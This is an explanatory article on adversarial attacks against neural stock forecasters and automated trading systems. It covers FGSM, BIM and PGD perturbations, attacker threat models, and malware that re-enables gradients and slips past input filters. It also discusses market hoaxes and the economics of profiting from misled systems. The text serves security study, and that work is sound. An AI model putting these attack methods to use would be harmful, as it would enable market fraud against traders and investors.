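# Adversarial attacks on deep-learning stock predictors and automated trading systems

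## How a trading system turns a forecast into a trade

An adversarial attack on a stock predictor deliberately changes the data a forecasting model receives to make the model give a wrong answer. The model is usually a neural network, a program that learns from past examples how to turn many numbers into a prediction. An attacker may change prices, orders or the text of a news item, and usually keeps the change small to avoid notice. Such attacks became prominent around 2014, when researchers found that faint noise could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Financial models may be vulnerable to similar attacks, and trading software can act on a wrong prediction before anyone has looked at it.

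An automated trading system is software that takes in market data, makes forecasts, chooses trades and places orders without a person approving each trade. The forecaster, which some papers call the alpha model, is the model inside it that predicts a price or only the direction of the next move. The rest of the system is mostly ordinary rules and bookkeeping. A wrong forecast does no harm until it changes an order, so an attacker who wants the owner to lose money needs the forecast to change an order despite those rules.

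### One trading day

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of a typical system into preparing the data, predicting, and carrying out an investment strategy. One example is the system that Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built for security research in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026). It trades shares in ten large US companies, including Apple, Nvidia and ExxonMobil, and makes at most one decision a day on each.

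After the market closes, the system collects five numbers for every stock: the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the number of shares traded. The forecaster takes the last 50 days of these, 250 numbers in all, and returns a predicted price for the next day. A threshold rule then turns the prediction into a decision. With current price P and forecast F, the system computes the expected change

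(F − P) / P

and buys if the result is above a set threshold, sells if it is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds. Selling here includes short selling, which means borrowing shares to sell now in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The threshold keeps the system from paying trading costs to chase very small predicted moves. Rizvani and colleagues tuned it on older data and left it fixed during the test.

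Suppose a stock closes at $200, the forecast is $203 and the threshold is 1%. The expected change is 1.5%, so the system buys. If the forecast were $201.90, the expected change would be 0.95% and the system would not trade. A forecast of $215 would lead to the same purchase as $203, because this system invests a fixed share of its capital on each signal, however strong.

If that share is 10% and the account holds $1 million, the order is for $100,000. The simulation places it at the next morning's opening so that it can't trade on a price before that price exists. At an opening price of $201, the money buys 497 shares. The simulation charges half a cent per share in commission, about $2.50, plus an allowance for slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get. If the stock then reaches $203, the position has gained a little under $1,000. The next day's decisions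 start from the new mix of cash and shares, so one changed order can affect many later ones.

Rizvani and colleagues also built a version that uses news headlines. A language model scores each headline between −1 and 1, and the system averages the scores over seven days. It then takes a weighted sum of that average and the expected price change and applies the same threshold rule to the result. Over 14 months of historical data, from February 2024 to April 2025, the price-only system gained 7.9% and the version with headlines gained 19.22%.

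Other systems work on much shorter timescales. Nehemya and colleagues studied high-frequency trading, in which software makes large numbers of trades within short periods. Their forecasters used 25 one-minute price records to predict whether a price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The system first divided the records into five five-minute blocks and computed each block's average price, the spread of its prices and the slope of its trend. Numbers like these, computed from raw data because they may help the prediction, are called features. Each forecast used 17 features.

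The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, surveyed and interviewed a sample of high-frequency trading firms in 2022. Its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, describes models with hundreds or even thousands of features, mostly computed from the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. For example, a firm might include the imbalance between buy and sell orders over the last microsecond, the last ten and the last twenty. But the actions that followed a prediction were hard-coded and limited to sending, amending or cancelling an order. The AFM pointed out that a firm can replace a trader's rule of thumb with a trained model without changing the line of code "if the price will be higher, buy". Some firms therefore answer "no" when asked whether they use machine learning in trading, even though it produces their price predictions.

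### The models that make the forecast

Research on attacks repeatedly uses four kinds of forecasting model. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results; logistic regression converts that sum into a probability that the price will rise. A multilayer network passes the inputs through several rounds of weighted sums, applying a simple non-linear function after each round, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. A one-dimensional convolutional network (1-D CNN) slides a small set of weights along the price series, which lets it detect a short pattern wherever it occurs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the series one step at a time and maintains a memory, with learned gates that control what it keeps.

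Developers train all four in much the same way. They feed in past data and the price changes that followed, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, now compete with these older designs. In one benchmark that Rizvani and colleagues cite, transformers had a lower typical error than LSTMs on eight of ten series of daily market data.

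It is harder to establish how much real trading relies on such models. In the AFM's 2022 sample, between 80% and 100% of the firms' algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. That figure includes methods from linear regression to neural networks, and the AFM cautioned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports a broader survey, which covered 323 institutions in the first half of 2025. Of 36 proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money), 26 used AI or planned to within a year, and 62% of those 26 used it to predict prices.

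Spending gives a rougher indication of how much trading firms rely on machine learning. *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Hudson River Trading, a quantitative trading firm, signed a multi-year computing deal, described as worth billions of dollars, for trading research and machine-learning models. *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺* (杨), a Chinese-language article relaying Bloomberg, reports that its competitor Jane Street runs tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and wants its own data centre to train models for uses that include predicting asset prices. Spending on this scale suggests that machine learning is more than a sideline for these firms, but it doesn't show what share of their trades follows from a neural forecast.

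Trading firms use language models mainly to analyze text. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* describes firms using them to find signals in messy material that is hard to fit into an ordinary trading model. In September 2025, Rizvani and colleagues questioned 27 finance practitioners, and 19 said that using AI or language models for news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry, though the sample was small and recruited by private invitation.

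Handing the whole decision to a language model is much rarer. In February 2026 the consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers around the world and found that 55% had built AI into at least one investment process. The common uses were research and signal generation, and far fewer managers used AI to construct portfolios or execute trades. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) likewise reports that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading but that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not. In the AFM's survey of 323 institutions, 78% had no plans to introduce AI agents within a year.

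### How good a forecast has to be

Stock forecasts are weak by the standards of most machine learning but can still be valuable. They are usually judged by directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that correctly predict whether the price will rise or fall. Nehemya and colleagues trained three forecasters (a multilayer network, a 1-D CNN and an LSTM), which scored between 65.6% and 68.3% on data not used in training. The test data held equal numbers of rises and falls, so guessing would have scored 50%. Nehemya and colleagues wrote that any accuracy above 50% can support a profitable strategy.

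Trading costs make that a little too generous. Suppose the price always moves by the same percentage m, up or down, and each trade costs a percentage c. A forecaster that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

(2p − 1)m − c

per trade, and breaks even at p = 1/2 + c/(2m). With moves of 0.5% and costs of 0.02%, the break-even accuracy is 52%. At 54% the system makes 0.02% per trade, or $20 on a $100,000 position, which adds up over thousands of trades. An attack that pulls accuracy down from 54% to 52% spoils only one forecast in fifty and removes the entire profit. A forecaster at 66% has much more room, and would have to lose 14 points before it stopped earning.

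Drops in accuracy of one or two percentage points are also hard to detect. Over 1,200 independent forecasts, chance alone moves measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. If a system's accuracy fell from 54% to 52% over that many forecasts, its owner could not tell whether the cause was an attack or chance.

### Measuring the forecast and measuring the account

Forecast measures compare predictions with what the market then did. Apart from directional accuracy, they measure error. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the forecast and the actual price. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared distance, so large misses weigh more. A forecast with a low error can still be worthless for trading. For example, predicting that tomorrow's price will equal today's gives a small error on most days, because most daily moves are small,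 but it never triggers a trade.

Cumulative return and the Sharpe ratio measure how well a trading account performs. Cumulative return is the percentage gain or loss on starting capital over a period. For example, an account that grows from $1 million to $1.079 million has returned 7.9%. The Sharpe ratio also accounts for how much returns vary. It is the average return, minus what a safe investment would have paid, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy that beats the safe rate by an average of 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05, or about 0.8 when scaled to a year of 252 trading days. Researchers usually calculate both measures from a backtest, which replays the strategy on historical data, and estimate the damage from an attack by running the same backtest with and without it.

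An attack that barely affects a model's predictions can still reduce the trading system's profit. Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026), in *SAMLAF*, describe an LSTM-based system that traded 38 stocks and gained 25% in a two-year simulation. In one trial, a slight change to one stock's price on a single day barely moved the LSTM's predictions, but it altered a trade, and the knock-on effects reduced the account's final profit. Such results are scarce. Apruzzese and Rizvani searched more than 7,000 peer-reviewed papers, along with several hundred found through Google Scholar, and counted only five on the security of machine learning in automated trading systems. Those five focused on damage to the model and mostly did not examine the effect on the account.

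### Adversarial examples and random noise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration is called the perturbation. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) retells the best-known case, in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph a panda, then labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a tiny change to each pixel. People can see hardly any difference between the two images. The added pattern looks like random noise, but the attacker has calculated it from the model. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering its value pushes the output towards "gibbon", and changes it in that direction by a fixed amount. The standard method for this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In an attack on a price forecaster, the attacker alters past prices instead of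 pixels. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker has chosen, such as a strong signal to sell.

Such small changes are powerful largely because their effects add up. Suppose a linear model has 250 inputs of equal weight, and an attacker shifts each one by one small unit. If every shift is chosen to push the output the same way, the effects total 250 units, whereas shifts in random directions mostly cancel and typically total about 16 units, the square root of 250. The chosen perturbation therefore has about 16 times the effect, even though each input moves by the same amount. With 17 inputs, the advantage shrinks to about four times. Neural networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over small changes.

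An attack should be compared with random noise of the same size. Price data contain errors even without an attacker; Nehemya and colleagues note that software bugs and mistaken orders make anomalies common in high-frequency data. Some forecasts also lie so close to the line between "up" and "down" that even a small random change can flip them. Suppose an attack cuts a forecaster's accuracy from 66% to 58%. If random noise alone cuts it to 60%, the forecaster was already fragile, and the attacker's skill accounts for two of the eight points lost. If noise leaves accuracy at 66%, the attacker's skill accounts for the whole drop. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when researchers report only the accuracy under attack.

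An attacker rarely has the target's model, but adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation built on one model can also mislead another. Hofweber and colleagues adopt an explanation from earlier work on images. Training leads a model to use any pattern that predicts the answer, including fragile patterns that a tiny change can break, and models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns even if their designs differ. Hofweber and colleagues expect this to hold for stock-forecasting models, since firms probably train them largely on public data. The AFM's 2022 interviews give some support to this, because many of the firms relied on similar order-book features. But firms differ in how far ahead they predict and how often they update their models, and both differences should weaken transfer.

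## Who the attacker is and what they can change

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who is attacking a system and how. For a trading system, it has to cover what the attacker wants, knows, can change and must avoid. Rizvani and colleagues set out the first three for their attack on the headline-reading system. Their attacker wants to lower the system's cumulative return. The attacker knows that the system turns headlines into scores, and knows at least one stock it trades, perhaps from watching earlier trades. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, its training data or the full portfolio. The attacker can alter only headlines about that stock, and only on a single day.

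The attacker must avoid expense, detection and arrest. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, limit the size of their attacks to keep the cost down. Nehemya and colleagues assume that the attacker must get past regulators who monitor the market and filters that discard abnormal prices. Apruzzese and Rizvani add that a trading system's owner who notices strange prices may switch brokers, which would end the attack. Their attacker therefore makes only changes that look like transmission errors.

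FGSM and similar methods need the model itself, so it matters how much the attacker knows about it. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its weights, while a black-box attack works without them, for example by using a substitute model to create an attack that also works on the target. According to Rizvani and colleagues, most earlier research on finance gave the attacker white-box access, control over the training data or influence over long stretches of price history. They consider all of these hard to get in practice because trading firms guard their systems closely.

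### Six entry points

The table runs roughly from entry points open to anyone to those that require access inside a firm.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Who receives the change | Assumptions that are hard to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting public text | An account, website or press-release service that the system reads | Every person and program that reads the text | The text reaches the model intact, and the system trades before anyone corrects it |
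| Placing orders | A trading account and capital | Everyone who watches that order book | The orders shift the forecast before the market moves on, and cost less than the attack earns |
| Tampering with the data feed | Control of the connection between broker and trader | One trading system | The attacker can alter prices in real time, and the trader has no second source to compare |
| Being or controlling the broker | A brokerage that traders trust, or a break-in at one | All customers who use the broker's data | No customer notices that the prices differ from those elsewhere |
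| Corrupting training data | Access to stored data, or long influence over published data | Every model trained on that data | The change survives data cleaning and testing, and still works after retraining |
| Changing the system's software | Access to the firm's computers or to a package it installs | Every system that runs the altered software | The altered code gets past integrity checks and review |

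Public text is the easiest input for an attacker to reach, but the attacker must still alter text that the trading system reads. Rizvani and colleagues consider headlines altered at their source, on their way to the trading system, or inside the company that sells the news feed. They think the last is very unlikely. But 16 of the 27 practitioners they questioned said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news used in trading models. An altered web page is therefore most dangerous to firms that collect headlines themselves, unless a provider passes the alteration on to its customers.

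The same practitioners rated how realistic it is that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into making a wrong trade. Fifteen chose "somewhat realistic" and nine "very realistic". But the question covered plain lies as well as subtle edits, so the answers don't show that practitioners expect attackers to use adversarial text.

An attacker can place orders without breaking into any system, and in Goldblum and colleagues' study the attacker is another trader. Other traders may accept the orders, leaving the attacker with unwanted shares. The orders also leave records. In June 2026 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), filed settled charges against a day trader over alleged spoofing, the practice of placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give a false picture of supply or demand. The alleged scheme brought in more than $1.3 million from over 150 thinly traded securities.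 It ran for at least three years, so detection can be slow.

An attacker who tampers with the data feed doesn't have to trade. In the simplest version Nehemya and colleagues describe, the attacker intercepts the broker's messages and passes on slightly different prices. Only one system receives the false prices, and the rest of the market is unaffected. A dishonest broker, or an intruder in an honest broker's computers, could send false prices to every customer. That might move the whole market, but many more people could notice a discrepancy.

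Poisoning means corrupting the data a model is trained on, rather than the data it receives in use. It takes more patience, because a change has no effect until the developers train a new model on the corrupted data. An outsider would also have to guess which data they will use and how they will clean it.

### Attacking the software around the model

An attacker who can change the system's software doesn't have to guess how the model works. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), a student research project at the University of Toronto, outlines malware that attacks a stock forecaster from inside its software package. The forecaster is N-HiTS, a neural network that combines predictions made at several timescales. Luszczynski trained it on 360 stocks from the S&P 500 to forecast 20 days of prices from the previous 100.

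Developers often distribute a trained model in a package with its inference library, the code that runs the model. In Python, importing a package automatically runs its start-up file. The malware is hidden in that file and rewrites the code that calls the model. Before each forecast, the added code uses the model to calculate a perturbation and applies it to the price data. When the program closes, the malware restores the original code, which removes some of the evidence.

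The malware gives an outside attacker white-box access to a model that would otherwise be a black box. To calculate the perturbation, it needs the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. Deployed software often switches gradient calculation off because forecasting doesn't need it, and the malware switches it back on. It also bypasses filters that inspect incoming data by changing the data after the filters have run.

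Luszczynski only outlines the malware, and tested the attacks by applying them directly to the model. The work therefore identifies a weakness but doesn't show how often the malware would get into a well-defended firm. Someone with this much access could instead overwrite the forecast or the order, but a small change to the prices may look more natural than a forecast that bears no relation to them.

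Making the model more robust would not stop an attacker who can replace its output. The firm also has to protect the files around the model and control who can change them. One defence is a hash, a short string computed from a package's files. If the developers publish the hash, users can recompute it to detect any later tampering. But if one of the developers inserted the malware before release, the hash will match. Luszczynski sees code review as the only clear way to prevent that.

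US authorities have charged an insider with tampering with a firm's models. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that a developer at the investment firm Two Sigma secretly manipulated at least 14 forecasting models between November 2021 and August 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleges, in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, that he changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved them and tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. Prosecutors say he did this to raise his pay, and that he received about $23 million for the year. He was a fugitive when they announced the charges in September 2025, and no court had ruled on them.

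ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that the developer blamed the firm's weak controls and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. In a separate case, the regulator said that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters, and that Two Sigma took four years to deal with the problem after staff raised it. The firm paid $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts. Nobody has alleged that the developer used adversarial examples, which he didn't need because he could change the models directly.

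### Making the victim lose and making a profit

Some attackers, such as a rival or a resentful former employee, may only want the victim to lose money. Even that is hard to guarantee because, as Apruzzese and Rizvani point out, a false price that causes a bad trade one day can also change the system's later trades and leave the victim richer than before.

An attacker who wants a profit has a harder task, because the victim's loss doesn't automatically become the attacker's gain. Suppose a false price makes a system buy 497 shares of a large company at $201. The seller is probably a stranger who receives the normal market price, and the order is too small to move that price noticeably, so the attacker earns nothing.

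To profit from a price move, the attacker needs a position that gains from it, enough capital to make the gain worthwhile, and good timing. If the attacker holds Q shares, the price moves by d in the right direction, trading costs c per share and the attack itself costs K, the profit is

Q(d − c) − K

Suppose a misled system moves the price of a $200 stock by five cents, trading costs one cent per share and the attack costs $20,000. The attacker needs 500,000 shares, worth $100 million, to break even. Fewer shares are needed if the price moves further, either because the stock is thinly traded or because many systems make the same mistake at once. Controlling a broker is attractive partly because it could mislead many systems at once.

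The attacker must also know which way the price will go. Luszczynski argues that merely making forecasts less accurate gives an attacker no clear advantage, and so designed attacks that shift the forecast up or down as the attacker chooses.

An attacker can also profit from a victim without changing its forecasts. In WatersTechnology's *Options Panelists*, a security consultant describes an unnamed automated trading firm whose systems occasionally ran a few milliseconds late over three months. According to the consultant, hackers had caused the delays and traded against the firm during them. The consultant said a firm in this position usually turns first to its analysts and developers, not its security staff. Nobody has publicly confirmed the account.

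### Recorded cases

The Emulex hoax of August 2000 is a well-documented case of someone profiting from false text. According to the SEC (2000), Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a Californian technology company, at an average of $80. The price then rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. He used an alias to send a false press release about the company's accounts and management to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had recently worked.

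Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 on the morning of August 25. After a news service ran a headline at 10:13, the price fell from about $104 to $43 in 16 minutes, temporarily erasing $2.2 billion of the company's value, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. Jakob bought back his borrowed shares just before the halt and made more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold three days later for a profit of over $186,000. His profit on the borrowed shares depended on timing, because at that day's closing price of $105.75 he would have lost about $77,000 on them.

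Jakob had the position, the capital and the timing, but within a week the SEC had sued him and the FBI had arrested him. He pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). A court also ordered him to give up about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, and to pay a penalty of $102,642.

In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency and falsely reported an explosion at the White House. The market plunged for three minutes, and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*.

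US prosecutors blamed the false tweet on the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Syrian government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes a spear-phishing campaign, in which hackers send deceptive messages to chosen people to steal their passwords. The announcement links the tweet to the group's political aims and mentions no attempt to profit from the fall in share prices. The Washington Times (2018) reported that two of the accused were still at large in May 2018.

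The AP hoax is weak evidence that anyone can fool a trading model. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, found that high-frequency traders did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, although most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds (Fortune, 2013). He concluded that people probably made the first trades and that algorithms joined in once prices were falling. Even a program that sold because of the tweet may have correctly interpreted an attack on the White House as bad news for the market and erred only in treating the report as true. The same applies to the Emulex release. Both hoaxes show that false text can move prices, but neither depended on a perturbation that made a model misinterpret its input.

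News searches up to November 2026 found no confirmed case of a gradient-based attack on a trading model. The searches were not exhaustive, and such an attack could easily go unnoticed. Rizvani and colleagues point out that a system under attack may still make money, just less than it otherwise would. A firm that discovered an attack might also prefer to keep quiet.

Criminals also have easier ways to steal from people who trade. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a fake trading program that installs malware on the user's computer. The malware replaces the user's cryptocurrency wallets with copies that send the passwords to the attackers, who can then steal without influencing a trade.

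## Gradient attacks on price forecasters

An attacker who has obtained a forecaster's weights, perhaps through malware of the kind Luszczynski outlined, can calculate which small changes to the price data will most harm its forecasts. The calculation resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the inputs instead of the weights and tries to increase the error instead of reducing it. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists seventeen types of attack on financial AI, two of which are the single-step and many-step versions of this attack.

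### The fast gradient sign method

Let x stand for the model's inputs, y for the correct answer, and L for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the forecast is. The gradient of L contains one number for each input, g₁, g₂ and so on, which tells how fast the loss rises as that input rises. If the attacker adds a small change d₁ to the first input, d₂ to the second and so on, the loss changes by approximately

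g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

Suppose the attacker may move each input by at most e. Each term in the sum is largest when the change has the same sign as the gradient and uses the full allowance. Applying that rule to every input gives FGSM:

x′ = x + e · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The loss then rises by about e times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. The size of each gradient doesn't affect how far its input moves, because the limit applies to every input separately. Moving an input that matters little doesn't reduce how far one that matters a lot can move.

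For example, a linear forecaster might multiply each of the last five daily returns (percentage price changes) by a weight, add the results, and predict a rise if the total score is positive. If the price does rise, an attacker increases the loss by lowering the score. FGSM with a step of 0.1 percentage points does this by lowering each return that has a positive weight by that amount and raising each return that has a negative weight by the same amount.

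| Day | Weight | Real return (%) | Altered return (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | **0.12** | **−0.03** |

The absolute weights add up to 1.5, so the attack lowers the score by 0.15 and the forecast changes from "up" to "down". Random changes of the same size rarely do this. Only two of the 32 ways to move five returns up or down by 0.1 points flip the forecast. These are the FGSM pattern and the pattern that differs from it only on day 2, which has the smallest weight.

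### Taking more than one step

In a neural network the gradient changes as the inputs move, so one large step can overshoot. The loss might rise for the first half of the step and fall during the second. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

next x = clip(current x + a · sign(gradient at current x))

Here a is a step smaller than e, and "clip" returns any input that has moved more than e from its original value to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way but starts from a random point within the limits. Steps that always increase the loss may reach only a minor peak nearby, and a different starting point may lead to a higher one. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, trace all three methods to image research: FGSM to Goodfellow and colleagues,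 BIM to Kurakin and colleagues, and PGD to Madry and colleagues.

The extra steps don't strengthen the attack against the linear forecaster above. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so ten steps of 0.01 end exactly where one step of 0.1 does. Against a neural network, several small steps can do much more damage than a single large one, but each step requires another gradient calculation.

The attacker can also make the altered data obey further rules. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) describes an optional "plausibility projector", which moves altered inputs back to values that satisfy the constraints of the original data. For daily prices, one such constraint would be that a day's highest price cannot be below its closing price.

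### The attacker does not know the future price

The formulas above include y, the correct answer. An attacker who alters a photograph of a panda knows that it shows a panda. The correct answer for a price forecast is a future price, which an attacker in a live market doesn't have. Researchers who work with historical data can look it up, which can make an attack seem much stronger than it would be in practice.

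Suppose a forecaster predicts price direction correctly 54% of the time, and an attack can flip any forecast. An attacker who knows the outcomes flips only the correct forecasts and reduces accuracy to zero. An attacker who doesn't know the outcomes can only flip every forecast, which also corrects the 46% that were wrong, so accuracy falls only to 46%.

A more realistic attack pushes the forecast away from the model's own original prediction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use that prediction in place of the true future values. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) also rules out using future values in attacks on forecasters built on language models. With a squared-error loss, the prediction initially equals its target, so the error and the gradient are both zero and FGSM changes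 nothing. PGD avoids this problem because it starts from a random perturbation.

### Prices, returns and overlapping windows

Many forecasters take returns as input, but an attacker who tampers with market data changes prices and so cannot choose the returns independently. Each price affects two returns, that day's and the next day's. If a share closes at $200 three days running and the attacker changes the middle price to $200.20, the first return rises by 0.1 percentage points and the second falls by about 0.1.

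In the linear example, the attack changed the five returns by −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 points. To produce those changes without altering the price before day 1, the attacker would have to shift the five closing prices by about −0.1%, 0, −0.1%, −0.2% and −0.1%. The day-4 price moves by twice the nominal limit. Over longer periods, price changes can exceed the limit by much more. For example, lowering 30 returns by 0.1 points each lowers the last price by about 3%.

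The link between prices and returns can also help the attacker. If the limit is 0.1% on each price, lowering one price and raising the next changes the return between them by 0.2 percentage points. The best combination of six altered prices lowers the linear score by 0.24, compared with 0.15 before. Lowering the day-4 price alone by slightly more than 0.15%, or about 30 cents on a $200 share, is enough to flip the forecast, because it lowers a return with a positive weight and raises the next one, which has a large negative weight. The natural way to exploit this link is to include the conversion from prices to returns in the gradient calculation, as Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) did in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*.

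Repeated forecasting also constrains the attacker. A model that makes a daily forecast from the past 30 days of prices will use each price in 30 successive windows. If the attacker calculates a new perturbation for each window, Monday's attack may require a higher price for a given day than Tuesday's does. A trading system that keeps its own record of past prices could detect the discrepancy.

Su and colleagues tested attacks that had to change a value the same way in every window containing it. They attacked four forecasting models, using data on electricity and road traffic, and allowed changes of up to 10% of each value. FGSM raised the average squared error by only 6.1% on readings from electrical transformers and by 8.0% on electricity consumption. The test put FGSM at a disadvantage, because when the changes from different windows conflicted, Su and colleagues picked one at random.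 Their own method adds up the gradients from every window that contains a value, and it raised the error on the transformer readings by 10.9%. That increase is still modest for changes of up to 10%, which suggests that experiments that attack each window separately overstate what an attacker could do to a continuous price record.

### A network that forecasts Google's share price

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, used FGSM to attack a small 1-D CNN. They trained the network on Google's daily prices from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on the remaining prices to 2018. The network read a 30-day window of daily price changes and gave a buy or sell signal based on the expected price 14 days later.

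The FGSM step was increased in ten equal stages to about $4.55, the average size of a daily price change in the data. At that step, the loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72. Accuracy also fell, as did profit in a trading simulation.

The $4.55 alteration was less than 1% of Google's share price, which was roughly $500 to $1,000 during the test years. But the network's input was daily price changes, and $4.55 was as large as a typical daily change. The alteration could cancel an ordinary $4.55 rise or double it. The alterations also accumulate if the attacker adds them to the daily changes, as the network's design implies. Thirty shifts of $4.55 in random directions would typically move the final price by about $25, and thirty in the same direction would move it by $137. Such alterations are much cruder than the faint noise in the panda photograph.

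The loss of 4.95 before any attack is also strange. Gallagher and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.69. If 4.95 is an average per forecast, the network did as badly as one that always gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.7%. It was probably very confident and often wrong. It could still have predicted the direction correctly more than half the time, because confident errors raise this loss sharply. If 4.95 is instead a sum over several forecasts, it can't be compared with 0.69.

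The network's loss varied between training runs even without an attack. When Gallagher and colleagues retrained it for a separate poisoning experiment, its loss on clean data was 2.65. The rise to 18.72 under FGSM is much larger than that variation, so the attack clearly disrupted the network. But a loss nearly four times as high does not mean four times as many wrong forecasts, since the network may have become more confident in mistakes it was already making. Gallagher and colleagues also did not test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the attack's calculated direction.

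Their second attack changed only one value in each 30-day window. The program altered each value in turn, ran every altered window through the network, and kept the change that produced the highest loss. This attack reduced simulated profit and the Matthews correlation coefficient about half as much as FGSM did. The coefficient measures classification quality and is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses.

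The single change could be as large as $10.40, more than twice the largest FGSM step. The total change per window was still much smaller, at $10.40 compared with about $137 when FGSM moved all 30 values by $4.55. Doing half the damage with less than a tenth of the total change is efficient for an attacker, although one large jump may be easier to notice than many small ones.

An attacker can also target only selected time steps. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) applied FGSM and BIM to a 1-D CNN that forecast household electricity use from a live data stream. They attacked fewer than 10% of time steps and reported forecast errors up to 2.42 times as high. However, they measured the error only at the attacked steps, which they chose because the model's prediction interval was unusually wide. They treated a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it normally means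 that the step is hard to predict. Some of the extra error may therefore come from the choice of steps rather than from the attack.

### Predicting the price itself

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, attacked models that predict a price rather than a buy or sell signal. They trained a CNN, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on about five years of Google stock data. Each network used 60 days of prices and trading volumes to predict the next day's opening price. They tested the networks on the latest 30% of the data.

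FGSM raised the root mean squared error by 16% for the CNN, 12.9% for the LSTM and 13.1% for the GRU. With 200 small steps and the same overall limit, BIM raised it about twice as much, by 35.2%, 27.2% and 28.9%. The gap widened at higher limits, where FGSM became less effective while BIM continued to increase the error, which is consistent with single large steps overshooting.

The attacker could change each normalised input by up to 0.2. If the inputs ran from 0 to 1, as the normalised prices suggest, that is a fifth of the whole range. In one example, the CNN's forecast rose from 0.781 to 0.864 under FGSM and to 0.975 under BIM. A change of this size doesn't require any special weakness in neural networks, because a rule that repeats today's price would also forecast 0.2 higher if an attacker raised that price by 0.2.

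Mode and Hoque also tested transfer by applying the data altered for one network to the other two. The table gives the increase in error on the Google data, with FGSM first and BIM second. The diagonal shows the direct attacks.

| Data altered to mislead | Error of CNN | Error of LSTM | Error of GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 16% / 35.2% | 16.9% / 24.1% | 16.2% / 23.4% |
| LSTM | 13.1% / 18.6% | 12.9% / 27.2% | 11.1% / 16.4% |
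| GRU | 13.8% / 19.7% | 11.6% / 16.3% | 13.1% / 28.9% |

Most of the damage transferred from one network to another. FGSM data made for the CNN did more damage to the LSTM than FGSM data made for the LSTM, 16.9% against 12.9%. A direct attack should do more damage than a transferred one, so this result suggests that FGSM fell well short of the worst possible perturbation. With BIM, direct attacks did more damage, as expected. The three networks used the same stock, input features and training period, which probably made transfer easier than it would be against a trading firm's own model.

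### Forecasts with a range of outcomes

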